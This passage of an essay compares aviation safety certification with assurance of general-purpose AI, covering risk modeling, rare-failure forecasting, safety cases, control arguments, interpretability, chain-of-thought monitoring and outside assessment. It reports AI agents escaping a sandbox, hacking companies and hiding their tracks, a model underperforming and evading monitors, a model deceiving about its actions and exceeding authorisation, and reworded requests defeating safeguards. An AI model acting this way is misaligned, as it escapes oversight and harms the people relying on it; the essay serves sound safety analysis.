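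When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used capability thresholds. The companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was. OpenAI still sorts models into levels, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. These levels resemble aviation's severity classes but have no probabilities attached. Anthropic rebuilt its policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which an aircraft manufacturer can't do with a certification requirement.

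Researchers have begun to calculate the missing probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm with expert estimates, and describes the field as still in its infancy. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk of cyberattacks without AI, then adjusts the estimates according to indicators of what AI models can do. It connects them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some probabilities depend on others, and uses both human experts and language models as estimators.

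The form of the result also matters. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of analysis, from naming the worst case to drawing a set of curves that show the probability of each amount of harm and the confidence in that probability. The FAA's accident forecast for the 737 MAX had no such curves, so it did not show how much the result depended on a guess about pilots.

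Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, opposed letting AI companies develop their own safety methods at all. They argued that the companies had replaced established methods with vague alternatives, which lowered safety standards and helped speed up military use of AI. In their view, a general-purpose model in a safety-critical or defence system has to meet the thresholds that already apply to such systems. Their argument is convincing where a threshold exists. A language model that controls part of an aircraft should have to meet the same limits as any other part, even if that keeps it off the aircraft. The argument is less helpful for a public chatbot, which has no established threshold.

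### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before releasing it to people who will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures from tests this small.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so researchers have estimated the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour. A request may cause no failure when tried once and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one. If 100,000 people each send a request with a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

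The forecast uses the ten riskiest requests in the test. The researchers converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plotted it against how rare a request with at least that score was. On logarithmic scales, the points for the riskiest requests fell roughly on a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of requests with at least that score, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest of, say, 100,000 requests after testing only 1,000.

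One comparison used 900 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were, but large misses brought the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

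These warnings are useful, but they fall far short of supporting 10<sup>-9</sup>. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to one day of ChatGPT messages means extending the line 2.5 million-fold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, the condition Ladkin and Littlewood insisted on for ordinary software, though Jones and colleagues acknowledged that attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

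Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the first step cheaper. They altered a model's internal signals so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change by weighting each answer:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability from the altered model

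Suppose half of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful answer was 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then about 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, but it requires access to the model's weights and another model to judge which answers are harmful.

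### Repeated and reworded requests

Angell and colleagues also measured the effect of repeating a request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using any techniques to get around the models' safeguards. They first recorded the answer each model gave to each request when it always chose its most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
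|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are fairly small models with public weights, so the percentages don't apply to the leading commercial models, but they do show that a single try can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but after repeated attempts Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to more of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B did.

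The wording matters even more. The researchers had another model paraphrase the requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading hatred of foreigners, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. Ten thousand samples are too few to confirm a rate as low as one in 8 million, but direct sampling did confirm that the riskiest paraphrases often produced harmful answers.

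This makes an average failure rate per message nearly useless against a determined user, just as it is against an attacker who finds the one message that stops a flight computer. If a harmful request succeeds once in 10,000 tries, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and rewording it may make success much more likely. A safety target that covers attackers would have to specify how many attempts they can make and how well they know the model. Developers can at least limit the attempts by blocking accounts that keep sending harmful requests.

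### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test, so its failure rate in testing may not match its failure rate in service. This problem does not arise for an aircraft pump, which wears out at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Williams and colleagues reduced this problem by replaying real conversations. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and counted failures in the new replies to predict its failure rate. After release, they compared the predictions with real traffic. Across 60 comparisons, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

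The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, the method predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it usually did better where rates changed substantially.

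Replaying conversations can't verify failure rates as low as aviation's. Researchers testing replay aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in about 3 of 100,000 replies, which is 30,000 times more often than one in a billion. They also gave the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. If conversations average ten messages, ChatGPT would have that failure about 25 times a day.

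The replayed conversations looked real to a model. The researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Some clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but the researchers found that this reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in the replays.

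Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's internal programming agents, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original conversation, the matching code and records of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

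Even a realistic test needs a rule for agents that cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Evaluators measuring an agent's failure rate would have to set that rule before testing, because a company that chose it afterwards could pick the result it preferred.

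## What disciplined informal argument can and cannot show about general-purpose AI

Even if nobody can measure how often a general-purpose model will do something disastrous, its developer can write down why it expects no disaster, support each step with evidence, and let others challenge the reasoning. Such an argument is informal because the evidence makes the conclusion more likely but doesn't prove it. Aviation also relies on informal arguments where risks can't be calculated, but they concern machines whose workings engineers understand.

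### How a safety case works

A safety case is the kind of explicit argument that Rushby didn't want aviation to use in place of its standards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that such cases could help AI companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate them.

DO-178C can leave most of its argument unstated because the industry has decades of experience with similar programs. AI developers have no such experience, so they have more reason to write the argument out.

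*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't, or, for very powerful systems, a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe.

An argument from inability is the easiest to support with tests. If a model can't solve hacking exercises that are easier than real attacks, it probably can't carry out the attacks. But the argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for cyberattacks, because its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

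An argument from safeguards, usually called a control argument, takes more work. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, works through one for a company's internal AI agent that might try to steal data. One team makes the model try as hard as it can to steal the data, while another runs the safeguards. Developers need to know only whether the model would get away with the theft, not whether it would ever attempt it by itself.

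Suppose the model fails in all of 1,000 independent attempts. The arithmetic for failure-free tests then puts its chance of success below about 0.3% per attempt, with 95% confidence. This bound applies in service only if the test team brought out the model's full ability, the safeguards work at least as well in use as in the test, and the developer has allowed for differences between test conditions and real use. The bound is only as reliable as the informal arguments for these three conditions.

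The same problem limits any safety case. Suppose its conclusion is that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a year. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the real risk would then be 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. More tests of the kind already in the argument won't reduce that figure much, because most of it comes from doubt about the argument. Reviewers can reduce it by finding mistakes, but they would have to be extraordinarily sure of the reasoning to accept a figure near 10<sup>-9</sup>.

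Proponents can fairly reply that companies release models anyway, and that a written argument lets outsiders see which assumptions the decision depends on. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds might not have lasted if reviewers had seen it next to the conclusion it supported. It is less clear how much discipline the written form provides. The Nimrod's safety case had that form and was still worthless, and in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) thought it necessary to rethink the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced models.

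### Trusting the parts around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby have spent decades on safety cases and were among the first to propose them, but they doubt that a developer can write a convincing one for a language model alone. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its environment, through hazards and requirements, to the final case, and they find that AI causes difficulty in two groups of these steps. The earlier steps need a known use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. In the later ones, engineers can't properly specify or verify a learned component, because verification depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance.

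Techniques that are good enough for everyday software are not enough for critical systems, which need confidence that is orders of magnitude higher. In 2024 the two found that nearly all the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined relied on weak methods, such as having testers attack the model, and on adjusting the model itself when something went wrong, an approach they compared to the fox guarding the henhouse.

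Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call alignment, meaning making opaque models reliably act as intended, "an intractable problem". They want engineers to treat the model as an untrusted black box and surround it with better-understood parts. Protection systems in nuclear plants already work similarly. They monitor pressure, temperature and a few other quantities, and keep the plant within safe limits without tracking everything that happens in the core.

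Suppose a company uses a language model to pay its bills. An ordinary program could block any payment above £5,000 or to an account that isn't on an approved list. Engineers can test that program thoroughly, and it works whether the model made a mistake or followed instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice. The fallback around the collision-avoidance network is strong for the same reasons.

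The approach is harder to apply to broader jobs. A program can recognise a payment of £50,000, but it can't recognise bad legal advice or a subtly flawed experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard to specify for general office work, and that checking an AI's output will often require another AI system. The checker should be different from the model it checks and demonstrably more reliable. If both are trained on much the same text, the two may well share blind spots, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

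A guard in an aircraft deals with a component that doesn't look for ways past it. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI got out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment that acts as a guard around an untrusted component, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents had hacked into companies that summer, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to cover their tracks.

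The failure supports Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint that developers had neglected the engineering around their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a more layered system, in which sandboxes and virtual machines hold the model, network barriers cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet during training, and monitors watch the model in most internal and external use. But the incident also weakens their case against working on the model itself. How often an agent probes its surroundings for gaps depends on its training, and every safeguard works better against a model that rarely does so. Bloomfield and Rushby had also called existential risk remote and a distraction, and urged policymakers to worry about fairly capable systems in human hands. That view doesn't fully account for agents that attack companies without being told to.

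Their advice is better for a product with a definite job, because the developer can list the hazards and build checks that don't depend on the model. When an agent writes software or does research all day, such checks cover less of what could go wrong, and it is hard to avoid some trust in the model.

### Proving that the worst can't happen

Another group of researchers wanted something firmer than an informal argument. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed what they called "guaranteed safe" AI, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, set up a programme along similar lines. The approach needs three things:

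- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a **safety specification**, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that people can check that the AI meets the specification, given the world model

If it worked, the guarantee would cover untested inputs, including those an attacker chose, as long as they fell within the world model. The proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks were small examples and concerned turning advice, which is easy to define.

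Most of the dispute concerns the first two items. To guarantee that an AI never helps anyone make a dangerous pathogen, the world model would need to predict which molecules harm people, which instructions a reader could carry out, and what the reader already knew. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to models rather than to the physical world, and that for the most serious threats nobody can expect models accurate enough or data complete enough to make the proofs meaningful.

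Bloomfield and Rushby, who are sympathetic to the idea, made the related criticism that the three components cover only three of their eight steps. The components don't explicitly include the analysis of hazards, the check that the safety requirements deal with all of them, or the overall case, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the work. The 737 MAX shows why these parts matter. A proof could have established that MCAS always responded to a high sensor reading as Boeing specified, and another could have shown that the response was safe if the world model had assumed that the sensor was right.

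Supporters can answer that a world model can include uncertainty instead of being exact, so that the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. That limit would still depend on someone judging correctly that the uncertainty is wide enough to include the truth. The better reply is to choose problems where the relevant world is small. A proof that a sandbox passes no data to the internet concerns software and network rules, which people designed and can describe precisely. It would still leave out faulty hardware and an employee who plugs in the wrong cable. I expect such guarantees to be useful for the safeguards around a model long before they cover what a model says to the public.

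### Looking inside the model

Aircraft engineers can make claims about conditions they never tested because they know how the parts work. The closest equivalent in AI is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If researchers found that a model refuses to help with weapons because of one internal mechanism, and that this mechanism responds to the meaning of a request rather than its wording, they would have some reason to expect the model to refuse requests worded in ways nobody has tested.

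Researchers can partly trace how a language model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers showed, for example, that a model worked out an intermediate fact before answering. They checked such findings by changing the model's internal signals and watching the answer change. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even successful cases captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. An aviation regulator would be unlikely to approve a flight computer if its engineers understood only a quarter of its responses.

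Interpretability can also help people find a problem they suspect. Another Anthropic team deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four groups to discover it. The three groups with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors this kind of access, but weaker evidence for interpretability alone, because searching the training data was also productive and the groups knew there was something to find.

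A scan of a model's internals that finds no sign of deception is harder to interpret, because the model may be honest or the tool may not recognise the form that deception takes in it. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported testing how well sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into separate features that people can label, could spot users with harmful intentions. A much simpler classifier did better on new kinds of data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

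Interpretability currently adds most to a safety case when it finds a fault or explains a failure that testers have already seen. It can't yet support the claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism, whereas aviation's knowledge of its designs comes closer to supporting the equivalent claim about an aircraft. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi's commentary on outside assessments of OpenAI, reports that the interpretability company Goodfire will place researchers at OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs, which suits the tools' strengths.

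### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than millions of internal signals. A monitor, usually another model, can check it for signs of cheating or sabotage. But the model generates this text and may leave out what influenced its actions. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2025 by adding hints about the right answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

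OpenAI has found that the method is becoming less reliable. In the safety overview, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card calls the change "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

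These results come mainly from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks this may largely limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. It reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

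That last result would be more reassuring if the monitors had stayed equally good. Flags could halve because the model misbehaves half as often, or because it misbehaves just as often but reveals it half as often. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests that check its actions, so the first explanation may well be right. Still, the ability to underperform unnoticed directly weakens two of the four kinds of safety case. An argument from inability assumes that the model tried its best on the tests, and a control argument assumes the same of the model playing the thief.

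The design of new models may make this worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes internal signals through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead the industry towards a common standard for keeping reasoning readable. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

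### What OpenAI wants to see before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability adds complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

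The technical part of a case covers three subjects.

- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. Developers track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders don't see the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that pleases them.
- **Containment.** Teams attack the sandboxes and the systems around them, using partly trained versions of the model. They keep records of everything the agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
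- **Monitoring.** Live monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an urgent alert goes to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically.

The rules for the people involved draw more on the lessons of certification. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately. Leaders answer for the case in their performance reviews.

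IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds a requirement similar to traceability in aircraft manufacturing. Developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

The dissent report is the best idea in the list because it gives one person the job of disagreeing. Nobody had that job when Boeing's engineers worried about MCAS's single sensor. But the guidelines cover how to reduce risks in much more detail than how small the risks must be. For instance, a reviewer is supposed to ask whether the monitors catch known misbehaviour, and must then decide how much of it they may miss. This makes the guidelines more like DO-178C's objectives than aviation's probability limits, but they lack the service record that defenders of DO-178C can cite.

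OpenAI has started to use safety cases and said in November that they were slowing its releases. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Ordinary testing revealed those faults, so the decision gives little evidence of how reviewers would treat a danger whose only sign was a doubtful step in an argument.

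### Who can refuse

Outsiders have much less power over an AI model than a regulator has over an aircraft design.

| Arrangement | Who examines the evidence | Who can refuse | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The regulator and delegated company staff | The regulator | Analyses, tests and development records against published rules |
| OpenAI's training safety cases | Company staff and senior leaders | Each senior reviewer, with power only inside the company | The safety case, the dissent report and the reply |
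| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Four independent organisations | None of them, though they can publish criticism | Models, code, training data and interviews |
| White House accord | The company and an external auditor | Nobody with legal force | The company's internal controls |

OpenAI's senior reviewers work for the company, as do the people in an aircraft maker's delegated unit, but no equivalent of the FAA oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In its November account, OpenAI said only that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

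President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI development on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could presumably write a damning opinion and the company could still release the model.

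The outside assessors get closer to the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it said fulfilled its commitments under the accord. The assessors can see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of that promise.

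Apollo's assessment shows how an outsider might test a safety case. Six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. They will look at four claims: that training didn't reward this, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can conceal its reasoning, a lack of detected attempts is less reassuring, just as a lack of fault reports is less reassuring for an aircraft whose failures can stay hidden.

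OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say in discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent proof, and if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms are decent for a private agreement, but publication is still Apollo's only sanction, and OpenAI keeps some control over which evidence readers see.

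An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. The week OpenAI published its guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme, and Korbak had studied why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The three wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, denied punishing them for their views, and said it remained committed to outside evaluators. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence, which OpenAI hasn't published.

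In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who has worked inside an AI company and now helps whistleblowers, saw the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Even on OpenAI's account, the company decides who may discuss its evidence with the people checking it. Boeing had some of that power too, when its employees had to try to settle concerns internally before taking them to FAA specialists. But the FAA could demand the documents and withhold the certificate, while an assessor who loses access to an AI company can only make that loss public.
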